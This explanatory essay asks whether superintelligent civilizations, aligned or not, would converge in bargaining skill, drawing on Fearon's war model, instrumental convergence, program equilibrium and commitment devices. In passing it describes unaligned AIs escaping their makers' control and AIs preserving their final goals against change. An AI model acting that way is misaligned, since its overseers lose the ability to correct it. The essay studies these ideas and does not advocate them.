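# Would all superintelligent civilizations become equally good at bargaining, whatever their values?

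## What is the claim, and what background does it need?

Writers on the long-term future sometimes imagine two civilizations that expand through space from distant stars until they meet. Each is run by its own superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Both want the matter and energy in the region where they meet. They can divide the region, or fight over it and lose part of its value.

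In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler (2023) asks whether a human-descended AI and an alien one would cooperate or go to war if they met, as some models of alien expansion suggest they eventually will. He thinks the answer depends heavily on what the aliens value. For instance, if they care a great deal about suffering, a conflict that causes much of it is less likely.

Bargaining ability could matter as well. Unions and employers who have no wish to harm each other sometimes go through long strikes that leave both sides poorer than if they had signed the final contract on the first day. People disagree about whether superintelligences could fail in the same way. One view is that they all become about equally good at bargaining, so whether an AI turned out as its makers intended affects war and peace only through the goals it ended up with. The opposing view is that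 early commitments, different starting points and mistakes can persist however capable the superintelligences later become.

### Aligned civilizations and competent bargainers

A civilization is aligned if its ruling AI pursues what the AI's makers would endorse. It is unaligned if the AI has other goals, perhaps because its makers trained it badly and then lost control of it. An aligned civilization isn't necessarily kind to strangers, since the AI's makers may have wanted conquest. Two aligned civilizations can also want incompatible things, because their makers may have had little in common.

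Bargaining competence means skill at decision theory, commitment and reaching deals. Decision theory is the study of how to choose, and the hard cases here are those where the result depends on what others do and expect. For example, a party deciding whether to give in to a threat has to consider that the other side may have made the threat only because it predicted that the party would give in. Skill at commitment is the ability to constrain one's own future conduct in ways that others have good reason to believe. Reaching deals means finding terms that suit everyone and agreeing on one set of terms before the talks collapse.

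Being good at bargaining is different from being generous. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who has directed work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, drew this distinction in an interview with the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours. He separated a cooperative disposition, which is niceness, from cooperative skill, which is the ability to solve the problems that keep parties from deals they would all prefer. A hard-nosed agent can have plenty of that skill. Dafoe pointed out that someone who sends an AI to negotiate wants it to represent them faithfully and doesn't need it to be nice.

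### The convergence claim

The convergence claim is that all superintelligences reach about the same high level of bargaining competence, so alignment affects conflict only through values. The closest published idea is what Dafoe calls the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most tasks.) According to this hypothesis, AIs get better at cooperating with each other as their general ability grows, until they can solve even global coordination problems. Dafoe names the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman as having argued for it. He himself treats the question as open, and he listed several objections in the 80,000 Hours interview. He also explained that if cooperation is a by-product of intelligence, people can concentrate on making AI safe and aligned, and leave the coordination problems to the AIs.

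The convergence claim extends this idea from AIs that share a planet to civilizations that have never met. The argument is as follows.

1. Bargaining competence serves almost any goal. An AI that wants to fill space with art and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips both lose resources in needless wars, so both have reason to bargain well. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means.
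2. Superintelligences can acquire bargaining competence. Nothing in decision theory, commitment or negotiation lies permanently beyond them.
3. Early differences wash out. Whatever an AI believed about bargaining in its first years, and whatever habits it started with, it later finds the errors and corrects them.
4. Therefore alignment changes the risk of conflict only through values.

Two AIs could have identical goals, even if only one was meant to have them and the other's makers wanted something quite different. If the convergence claim is true, another civilization that meets either AI runs the same risk of war.

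The argument depends most on Premise 3, because that premise has to cover binding commitments as well as ignorance. An AI can overcome ignorance by studying. But if it made a binding threat or promise in its first years, it might come to see that commitment as foolish and still be stuck with it, because binding commitments are designed so that whoever made them cannot undo them.

### The persistence claim

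Defenders of the persistence claim hold that early commitments, path dependence (the lasting influence of early conditions on later outcomes) and bargaining mistakes can last at superintelligent levels. They can accept premise 1. They mainly dispute premise 3, and premise 2 insofar as it implies that every bargaining problem has a solution that enough intelligence will find.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives both temporary and lasting reasons why conflict might occur. Some concern the early period, when AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can make themselves transparent to one another. These reasons apply to mature civilizations only if something from the early period survives. Clifton thinks it might, and he wants the first AI-assisted deliberation about bargaining to start from conditions good enough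 to avoid locking in catastrophic commitments. Another reason applies however capable the agents are. They will sometimes have to make commitments while still uncertain about what others have committed to, and those commitments may be incompatible.

The conclusion of the convergence argument could hold even if the persistence claim is true. Suppose superintelligences keep making bargaining mistakes, but aligned and unaligned ones make them equally often. Premise 3 would then be false, but alignment would still affect conflict only through values. To overturn the conclusion, a defender of persistence must also show that the lasting differences are related to alignment, for instance because makers who keep control of their AI also steer its early commitments.

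### Skill, procedure and outcome

Much of the disagreement is about what exactly is supposed to converge. Suppose two excellent drivers, one from Britain and one from France, meet on a narrow road in a country without traffic laws. They are equally skilled and follow the same procedure, which is to keep to the side that other drivers keep to. But the British driver keeps left and the French driver keeps right, so they collide head-on.

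Civilizations could likewise converge in skill without converging in decision procedure, and in procedure without reaching compatible outcomes. Convergence in skill would mean that each bargains as well as its own standards allow. Convergence in procedure would also require them to share those standards. Philosophers disagree over whether to rate an act by what it causes or by what it is evidence for, and the two standards sometimes recommend different acts. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on norms among advanced civilizations, treats coordination without contact as depending partly on whether civilizations adopt compatible decision theories. Convergence in outcome would mean that their demands are compatible when they meet. Premises 1 and 2 are mostly about skill, but peace requires compatible outcomes.

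The convergence claim requires coordination but not shared values, so its proponents can suppose that the two civilizations want entirely different things and always will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) draws this distinction in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, where he describes two ways advanced civilizations might come to form a cohesive whole. Their development might lead them all to much the same preferences, or they might coordinate even though their preferences differ.

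### The puzzle of war

The political scientist James Fearon framed the question of why capable parties would ever fight in the form that most later work uses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he observed that the costs of war give both sides a reason to look for a settlement beforehand, and he illustrated the point with a small calculation.

Take a resource worth 100 units. If the two sides fight, each has a probability of 1/2 of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 20 units whoever wins. The expected value of war to each side is

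0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30.

So neither side should accept less than 30. Any split between 30–70 and 70–30 gives both sides more than war does, except at the two end points, where one side gets exactly what it would get from war. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to conflict. A deal leaves the two sides with 100 units in total, compared with 60 after a war.

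The result holds well beyond these numbers. Let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. A gains from any deal that gives it a share greater than *p* − *a*, and B gains from any deal that gives A a share less than *p* + *b*. As long as fighting costs something, some deals benefit both sides. A difference in strength changes which deals do so, but doesn't eliminate them. If A would win nine times in ten, war is worth 70 to A and −10 to B, so both sides do better with any division that gives A between 70 and 100 than they would by fighting.

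Fearon's argument depends on three assumptions, all of which look plausible for superintelligences. First, there must be a true probability of victory that both sides could in principle agree on. If each side felt certain of winning, each would value war at 80, and no division of 100 units gives both sides 80. Second, neither side may prefer a gamble for the whole prize to a sure share equal to the gamble's average payoff. Dafoe suggests that an AI, unlike most people, might value every further unit of wealth as much as the last. Such an AI would be indifferent to risk, which satisfies the assumption and leaves the range at 30 to 70. Third, the prize must be divisible. A region of space should be easier to divide than a throne, and Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, since parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

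The remaining question, which Powell (2006) calls the inefficiency puzzle, is why states sometimes fail to reach an agreement that would have given each of them more than it has after fighting. Fearon's answer is that the parties may have private information about their strength or resolve and reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit themselves to the deal. Suppose the two civilizations agree on a 50–50 split, and a thousand years later one has grown much stronger. The other has little reason to trust its promise not to reopen the division unless something makes it keep that promise. Human societies often rely on an outside authority to enforce promises, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of contracts between AI agents, points out. Two civilizations that meet in deep space have no such authority above them, so something else would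 have to make their commitments credible.

### Why the range does not pick a deal

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from war to a 45–55 split is a Pareto improvement, because both sides had 30 and now have more. Moving from 45–55 to 55–45 is not, because one side loses the 10 units that the other gains. Two sensible parties looking for Pareto improvements will therefore leave war for a deal in the bargaining range, but they can't choose between deals like these in the same way. They then have a bargaining problem, in which several deals are better than conflict for everyone but the parties prefer different ones.

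Suppose each side names the share it wants. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for, and otherwise they fight. Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium because a side that asks for more starts a war worth only 30 to it, and a side that asks for less gets less. Demands of 65 and 35 are also an equilibrium for the same reason, as are 31 and 69. Even parties who understand the theory perfectly therefore face a continuum of peaceful equilibria and can't use the theory to decide which one to play.

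An equilibrium also presupposes that the parties know each other's strategies, and Clifton stresses that rationality alone does not guarantee this. Suppose A expects B to settle for 35 and asks for 65, while B expects A to settle for 40 and asks for 60. The demands add up to 125, and each side gets 30. Either could have done better by accepting the other's terms.

A wider range of acceptable splits doesn't help the parties choose one. If each side would lose 45 units by fighting, war is worth only 5 to each, and the range stretches from 5–95 to 95–5. The parties then have more reason to avoid war, but they also have more to disagree about. A credible commitment can settle the dispute in favor of whoever makes it. If A commits to fighting rather than accepting less than 65, and B believes this and has made no commitment of its own, B does best to accept 35. If B has made the same commitment,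 they fight.

Even if the convergence claim is true, wars could still happen. Fearon assumes that each side loses something by fighting, and he notes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. In the example, a civilization that got more than 40 units of satisfaction from the war itself would prefer war to any split the other side could accept, however skilled the negotiators were. Proponents of the convergence claim can accept this, because a taste for war is one of an AI's values, and they already hold that alignment can matter only through an AI's values.

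## Why would any superintelligence become good at bargaining?

The case for convergence starts from two theses in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

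The other is the instrumental convergence thesis, on which premise 1 relies. Bostrom lists five aims that help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

### Any values, the same skill

Similar reasoning seems to apply to bargaining, though it isn't on Bostrom's list. Suppose the sand-counter meets an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. They dispute 100 units of resources, and war is worth 30 units to each. An even split gives each of them 50, which is 20 more than war does. The sand-counter can turn the extra units into counting machines, and the other AI can turn them into computers. Neither has to value peace or care what happens to the other. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on AI and hard power, applies the same logic to rival states. It argues that they would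 all gain by having AIs negotiate an agreement, because competition is costly and its outcome uncertain.

The orthogonality thesis also implies that if bad training gives an AI goals its makers didn't intend, that is no reason to think it will pursue those goals clumsily. When a galaxy's worth of resources may depend on one negotiation, any AI that has a use for them has a huge incentive to study negotiation first. If a theorem about bargaining would help, a superintelligence shouldn't need humans to find it.

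So far, this shows only that nearly every AI has a reason to bargain better, but the convergence claim requires that they all end up about equally good. As the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a rational system divides its resources among its parts so that a little more would do as much good in one part as in any other. An AI that expects to meet many rivals would therefore devote more resources to bargaining than one that expects to have its part of the universe to itself. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an AI could want power to some extent without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity.

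Defenders of convergence can answer that studying bargaining takes few resources compared with what is at stake. Suppose an AI puts the chance of ever meeting a rival at one in a thousand, and thinks that good bargaining would then save a fifth of its resources. It should be willing to devote up to one five-thousandth of them to preparation. For a civilization with 100 billion stars, that is the output of 20 million stars. This seems a good answer for anything an AI can learn by thinking harder.

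### Finding and repairing flaws

An AI may also start out with bad habits, and the self-correction argument is meant to show that it will get rid of them. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) began with circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors have an incentive to find such flaws and profit from them, so markets and natural selection push agents towards rationality. But these pressures only act on flaws that some competitor is already exploiting. An AI that can examine its own design will look for every weakness, including those that nobody has exploited yet, and remove the ones that are easy enough to fix. Omohundro therefore described rational systems as a kind of attracting surface, towards which self-improving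 systems move from different starting points.

Overconfidence is a bargaining flaw that an AI can discover in itself. If two AIs both overrate their chances of winning a war, there may be no division of the disputed goods that both prefer to fighting. Each can discover that it overrates itself by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. Once both have corrected for this, there is again a division that both prefer to war.

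Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume. Omohundro himself considers it delicate, because a change that subtly altered an AI's goals could make it work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. He still expects AIs to go ahead after studying themselves carefully. This danger seems smaller for a repair like better forecasting, which needn't change the AI's goals.

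A superintelligence also might not find the repairs worth making. If an agent's beliefs violate the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favorable to it but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to fix its beliefs, and leaving them alone saves effort. A superintelligence that rules its region unopposed is in a similar position until another civilization arrives. It can still prepare for that meeting, and has a strong incentive to, but it won't have had rivals to expose its weaknesses.

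Self-correction works least well on commitments that an AI has built into its goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make its promises believable by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify this. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar device for threats, in which an AI gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the AI itself, and reveals this to potential attackers. Bostrom and Omohundro both expect AIs to protect their final goals from change in most circumstances. An AI that later reviewed its own design would therefore want to keep its desire for revenge, even if the threat had turned out badly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes part of this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, AIs could abandon bad threats more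 easily, but others would have less reason to believe promises built into an AI's goals.

### Similar paths to the stars

Selection is a separate reason to expect convergence. Perhaps few intelligent species produce a civilization that spreads through space, and those that do may have been selected by similar contests. Life that uses carbon and water may produce such civilizations sooner and more often than other kinds, since its ingredients are abundant and its chemistry is versatile. On each planet one intelligent species comes to dominate, probably a social one whose members learn well from each other. Regions, states and companies then compete, and those that encourage science and trade tend to pull ahead. Finally, a small group of individuals shapes the first superintelligence. On Earth that group might be ten people or ten thousand. If similar contestants tend to win each contest, the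 groups on different planets will resemble each other more than randomly chosen intelligent beings would.

Some of these pressures act directly on cooperation. Every large society has to deal with free riders and delegate work to people who know more about it than their employers do, so norms of reciprocity, accountability and punishment may evolve in many places. Civilizations that are very bad at settling internal disputes may destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons before they expand into space. The civilizations that expand fastest will control the most space, so a traveler is more likely to meet one of them than a slow-growing one.

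This argument is speculative and includes only reasons to expect similarity, with no matching search for reasons to expect difference. It is also about the AIs' makers, while the convergence claim is about the AIs themselves. An AI that escaped its makers' control might keep the bargaining habits it learned from their records, or it might drop them. If aligned AIs kept those habits and unaligned ones didn't, selection would make alignment matter for bargaining, whereas the convergence claim requires that it not matter.

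The contests also mostly test how well the members of a civilization get along with each other. Britain and France would both survive a filter that eliminated countries with too many car crashes, but because the British drive on the left and the French on the right, a driver from each can still collide on a road without rules. Similarly, two civilizations could each reach the stars with excellent customs for dividing things among their own members, and those customs could be incompatible.

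### Bargaining with random goals

The premise that bargaining competence serves almost any goal can be tested more formally. If it is true, an AI with a randomly chosen goal should be likely to take an opportunity to become a better bargainer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines instrumental convergence in a similar way. It uses a "random agent", which has randomly generated preferences, maximizes expected utility and breaks ties by chance. An aim is convergent if this agent is likely to choose the branch of a decision that serves the aim better.

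The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, put Bostrom's list through a test of this kind. He represents an AI's desires by giving every possible world *W* a number *D*(*W*), which is higher the better that world satisfies the AI. The expected utility of an act *A* is then

EU(*A*) = Σ *P*ₐ(*W*) × *D*(*W*),

where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of world *W* on the supposition that the AI does *A*. Gallow draws the numbers *D*(*W*) at random. Every world has the same average value, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another. He also lets the AI care about which act it performs as well as about the results.

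Under these assumptions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If the only options were war and a peace deal, an AI with random desires would be as likely to prefer war as peace. But Gallow finds that some kinds of choice become more likely than others when the AI has more options or makes a series of choices.

- **Leaving less to chance.** This result requires the random numbers to follow a bell curve. Gallow measures how concentrated an act's possible results are by the square root of Σ *P*ₐ(*W*)². An act that is certain to bring about one world scores 1, and an act that could bring about any of four worlds with equal probability scores 1/2. The expected utility of the uncertain act is an average over good and bad worlds, so it is seldom the best on a long menu, and seldom the worst.
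- **Having more choices later.** Suppose an AI sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If its desires follow a bell curve and every plan leaves equally little to chance, each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be its favorite. So it has a 90% chance of letting the first one go.
- **Keeping its present desires.** An AI with new desires may later choose something that its present desires rank lower. In many simple cases, this makes it more likely to keep the desires it has.

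Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. None of the three biases he did find is towards bargaining skill, but he didn't test for that.

One of the two biases Gallow describes, toward choices that leave more options later, might still favor learning to bargain, because an AI that can make believable promises can enter deals that other AIs can't. But the AI may not know in advance how it will choose once it has learned, so learning could also leave more to chance, which the other bias disfavors. Gallow makes the same point about cognitive enhancement. When a reader asked him about a decision where the two biases conflict, he said he had no idea which would be stronger. Bargaining skill can also remove options. A civilization that can't understand demands is a poor target for extortion, and it may lose that protection by learning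 to negotiate. Gallow's results therefore give at most weak support to the idea that bargaining skill is convergent.

The results weaken the convergence claim less than they seem to, because the desires of civilizations that meet in space are not a random sample of possible desires. In the same exchange, Gallow says that critics should object to how he spreads probabilities over desires, and he asks which distribution they would use instead. Part of the answer is that an AI that doesn't care about resources has little reason to send probes to other stars, so the AIs that meet will mostly have goals that require matter and energy. Losing resources in a war would set back those goals. Premise 1 survives if it covers only goals like these, but it still doesn't show that the AIs will all become equally skilled at bargaining.

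### Flaws that stay hidden

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes that even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might have stable errors in its decision theory. Casper defines an Achilles heel as a weakness that design or training can introduce and that then remains in the system. It causes failures in unusual situations but does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

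One of Casper's examples is a game with two boxes. A predictor who has read the AI's source code puts −$1 in the box it expects the AI to choose and $3 in the other. An AI that considers only what its choice causes will reason that the boxes are already filled, so it must think at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of containing the $3. Choosing that box therefore seems worth at least $1 on average. The AI plays, the predictor is right, and the AI loses $1. It reasons the same way in the next round. An AI could go a long time without meeting a predictor like this, but an alien superintelligence is one of the few things that might act as one.

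Casper also gives an argument that supports convergence, which is that an AI may fix a weakness simply by learning that it has it. An agent with any useful decision theory can recognize the theory's mistakes by applying it to the question of whether to keep using it. The AI in the box game can work out that it will keep losing and rewrite itself before the next game. If it designs a successor, it also has no reason to repeat the peculiar training that introduced the flaw. Casper therefore concludes that most Achilles heels are not stable by default once a system builds successors or subordinate agents. A civilization that expands across space would presumably build many such agents.

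The reply is convincing for the box game, because the AI loses money by its own accounting and can discover this by simulating the game. Simulating a negotiation with aliens is harder, because the AI has to guess how they bargain. If it guesses wrong, a bad strategy can pass every test.

### Problems posed by nature and by other agents

Two civilizations that have never met would probably build similar bridges. Gravity works the same way in both places, so a bridge that stands up in one would stand up in the other. Engineering solves physical problems, so its success doesn't depend on what other agents are like.

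Parts of bargaining competence resemble engineering. There is a correct way to estimate the odds of a war from given evidence, and theorems in game theory are true everywhere. Some problems of cooperation are also mainly technical. If two sides prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race and lack only a way to check on each other, better inspection technology helps both. It is reasonable to expect superintelligences to end up with much the same abilities in these areas.

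Deciding how much to ask for is different. Suppose each party in the dispute over 100 units can ask for 35, 50 or 65. As before, if their demands add up to more than 100, they fight and get 30 each. The table shows what an AI receives on average from each demand, depending on what kind of neighbors it has.

| The AI's demand | 80% of neighbors ask for 35, 20% for 65 | All neighbors ask for 50 | 10% of neighbors ask for 35, 90% for 65 |
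|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 35 | **35** |
| 50 | 46 | **50** | 32 |
| 65 | **58** | 30 | 33.5 |

Each demand is the best choice in one neighborhood and the worst in another, so which one is most skillful depends on who the neighbors are. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For bargaining, that account would have to mention the other parties, since the same habit promotes an AI's goal among some of them and sets it back among others.

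This limits what self-correction can do. If an AI from the first neighborhood examines its record, it finds that asking for 65 has served it better than anything else would have, so it has no error to correct. But if it meets an AI that learned the same lesson in a similar neighborhood, their demands add up to 130 and they fight. A superintelligence would realize that a stranger may not resemble its old neighbors, and would try to predict what the stranger will do while the stranger tries to predict it. Unless they can inspect each other's decision procedures, each has to rely partly on assumptions it formed in its old neighborhood. Bostrom raised a difficulty of this general kind in 2012, warning that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates the convergent reasons in ways that nobody fully understands.

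Chess is a contest between agents that has perfect play, but it differs from bargaining because one side's gain is always the other's loss. In games like chess, some strategy guarantees a player a certain result against any opponent, so players can aim at the same standard without knowing whom they will face. In the dispute over 100 units, an AI can also guarantee itself 35 by asking for 35, whatever the other side demands. But if both AIs play safe in this way, 30 units go unclaimed, and either AI could have asked for 65 without starting a war.

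## Which causes of war disappear when commitments and information can be verified?

An AI that could prove how strong it is and bind itself to keep its promises would have solved the two problems that Fearon considers the main causes of war between rational states. Both look like engineering problems, so the claim that superintelligent civilizations become equally good at bargaining should be most plausible here.

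Clifton extends Fearon's work into a list of reasons why rational agents might fight a war that leaves them all worse off than some available deal:

- Private information: one side doesn't know how strong the other is, or how willing to fight, and the other side can't or won't show it.
- Inability to commit: a deal would suit both sides, but at least one of them would later have reason to break it.
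- Indivisible stakes: the parties can neither divide the prize nor draw lots for it.
- Miscoordination: the parties could make and keep a peaceful deal, but each acts on a wrong guess about what the other will do.

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. Fearon's own list leaves out miscoordination because he assumes that parties will find a good equilibrium if one is available.

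### Hidden strength

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, and war costs each side 20. If B is strong, it wins a war with probability 0.7, so war is worth 70 − 20 = 50 to it. If B is weak, it wins with probability 0.3, and war is worth 10. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong. A makes a single offer, and if B rejects it, they fight.

A can offer 50, which B will accept whether it is strong or weak, and keep the other 50 for certain. Or it can offer 10. A weak B accepts this, leaving A with 90. A strong B fights, and A then wins only three times in ten, so it expects 30 − 20 = 10. On average the low offer gives A

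0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70.

A therefore offers 10, and war follows one time in four. A hasn't made a mistake, and it would take the same gamble whenever it thought B was more likely to be weak than strong. Better reasoning wouldn't help A unless it also had better evidence about B.

A learns nothing by asking B how strong it is, because if A believed the answer, a weak B could get 50 instead of 10 by claiming to be strong. Fearon proved that talk alone generally leaves the risk of war unchanged in a model of this kind. He gives an example from July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Mobilizing troops is more convincing than talking, but only because it creates a real danger of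 war, which a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to risk.

Proof works better. If B can show that it is strong, A will offer it 50 and keep 50, when a war would have left A with 10. A's average result rises from 70 to

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80,

and the war never happens. A strong B gains nothing from an offer of exactly 50, since it could get as much by fighting, but A can promise 55 to any B that proves its strength and still come out ahead. A weak B has no strength to prove, so A can infer from its silence that it is weak.

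The same reasoning applies when there are many levels of strength. The strongest parties reveal their strength to get better terms. Everyone then knows that a silent party isn't one of the strongest, so the next strongest have reason to reveal their strength too, and so on down the scale. Game theorists call this unraveling.

AIs may be much better than governments at giving this kind of proof. Clifton suggests that an AI could make copies of itself and let the other side inspect them until that side is satisfied.

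But unraveling can fail if a party can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much more about their army's quality than the Russians did. Fearon explains that Russia would have had no reason to believe them if they had simply said their army was strong, and that explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes a similar case, in which inspectors who measure an army's strength also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack.

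Suppose B would lose 15 units in such an attack. If a strong B lets A's inspectors in, A will offer it 50 and then attack the weak point, which leaves B with 35. B can get 50 by keeping its secret and fighting, so it will refuse the inspection unless it can rely on A not to misuse what the inspectors learn.

### Treaties between changing powers

Promises can also matter when neither side has secrets. Fearon explains preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, as a failure of commitment. Suppose the disputed region yields 100 units in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period, but it grows stronger and would win with probability 0.9 in the second. Each side still loses 20 units by fighting.

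In the second age, war would be worth −10 to B, so A can claim all 100 units and B won't resist. The most that A can offer B in the first age is the 100 units available then. But if B attacks at once, it can expect

0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140.

So B attacks. Both sides would have preferred a treaty that gave B all 100 units in the first age and 60 in the second. B would have received 160 units instead of 140, and A would have received 40 instead of the 20 it can expect from the war. B has reason to fear the terms A will be able to demand, even if it is sure that A will never attack.

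A could prevent the war by committing itself to leave B more than 40 units in the second age. One way is what Clifton calls a value handshake, in which the two AIs build a successor that will keep their treaty because its goal is to carry it out. If both hand their weapons to the successor, A will have no separate force with which to break the deal when it grows stronger. Both sides can watch every step of the successor's construction, which should be easier than checking code from a stranger, who may really be running something else.

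Fearon mentions a less drastic remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. A and B could then remain separate powers, but they would need to know which resources will matter in a future war.

### Programs that read each other

Another commitment problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A and B have agreed to split the 100 units equally, but either would win a war with probability 0.8 if it attacked by surprise. If both attack at once, each wins with probability 0.5. War costs each side 20, as before. The table gives A's expected result first and B's second.

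| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A attacks | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if neither had attacked.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players who act through computer programs can keep the peace even if they play only once. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. The programs match, so each player gets 50. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks, and A gets at most 30. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so peace is an equilibrium. In effect, each player has promised to cooperate if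 the other does, in a form the other can check.

Tennenholtz proved that the method works in any game with a finite number of players and strategies. Programs can sustain any result that the players could reach by choosing or randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to punish it. He assumed that every program can read the others' true code and eventually stops, and that the players carry out whatever their programs choose.

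These equilibria are fragile. If one program contains an extra space, the two no longer match and there is a war. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that AIs built for different purposes may need very different code. Civilizations from different stars are even less likely to write identical programs. Several researchers have therefore designed programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is written. One type cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

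A simpler design comes from Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*. In the example, his program would keep the peace with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it would simulate what the other program does when facing it, and do the same. Two programs of this kind might seem bound to go on simulating each other forever. But at each level of simulation there is a 1% chance that a program simply keeps the peace, so the chain eventually ends. Each program further up the chain copies that choice, and both players keep the peace. A player that always attacks can expect only

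0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.3

against this program, far less than the 50 it could have had. Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also describe programs that simulate their opponents as more robust than Tennenholtz's.

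Civilizations can use these devices even if they disagree about decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates acts by what they cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) rates them by what they are evidence for. Agents following the two theories can choose differently in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of themselves. An EDT agent may cooperate because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will too, while a CDT agent defects because its choice doesn't affect the copy's.

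When programs read each other, however, A's choice of program does affect what B's program does. A CDT agent therefore has an ordinary causal reason to submit a program that cooperates with cooperators. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that one can use standard game theory to analyze the choice between programs from the point of view of whoever submits them. But the program must bind the CDT agent. If the agent could override the program at the last moment, it would attack, and a well-informed opponent would expect this.

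### Dividing a prize that can't be split

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a broader result for two-player games with finitely many strategies, where each player knows what is at stake for the other. Each player chooses a commitment device, which selects that player's move based on the device the other has chosen. In one example, two divorcing spouses can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither can gain by switching to a tough one, because the other spouse's lawyer would become aggressive too.

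Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by having each commitment device respond to the other device itself rather than to the move that device makes.

They proved that, for any game of this kind, a single set of commitment devices can produce, in equilibrium, any result the players could reach by randomizing their actions together. The only condition is that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if its opponent tried to minimize its payoff. Either player can decline to commit and play the original game.

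Randomizing together is useful when a prize can't be divided. In one game, each player can fight for a prize or give it up. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each on average, and if both give up, neither gets anything. Players who randomize separately will sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up, so the best equal result they can reach is 3⅛ each on average. If they tossed a coin for the prize, they could average 5 each.

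A coin toss settles a dispute over an indivisible prize only if the loser has to accept the result. This is why Clifton includes randomly dividing a prize among his examples of the commitment problem, and why Powell argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Two civilizations might also lack a coin that both trust. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player secretly write down 1 or 2. One player gets the prize if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they don't. Each player can guarantee itself an even chance by choosing its number at random, whatever the other does.

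### Revealing a secret only to those who won't misuse it

Conditional commitments can also protect B's weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the work of Kalai and colleagues to games in which the players have private information. Each player's commitment device controls both what the player reveals and how the player acts. B could choose a device that reveals B's strength and weak point only if A's device will make an acceptable offer and not exploit the weak point. If A chose any other device, B's would withhold the information and punish A.

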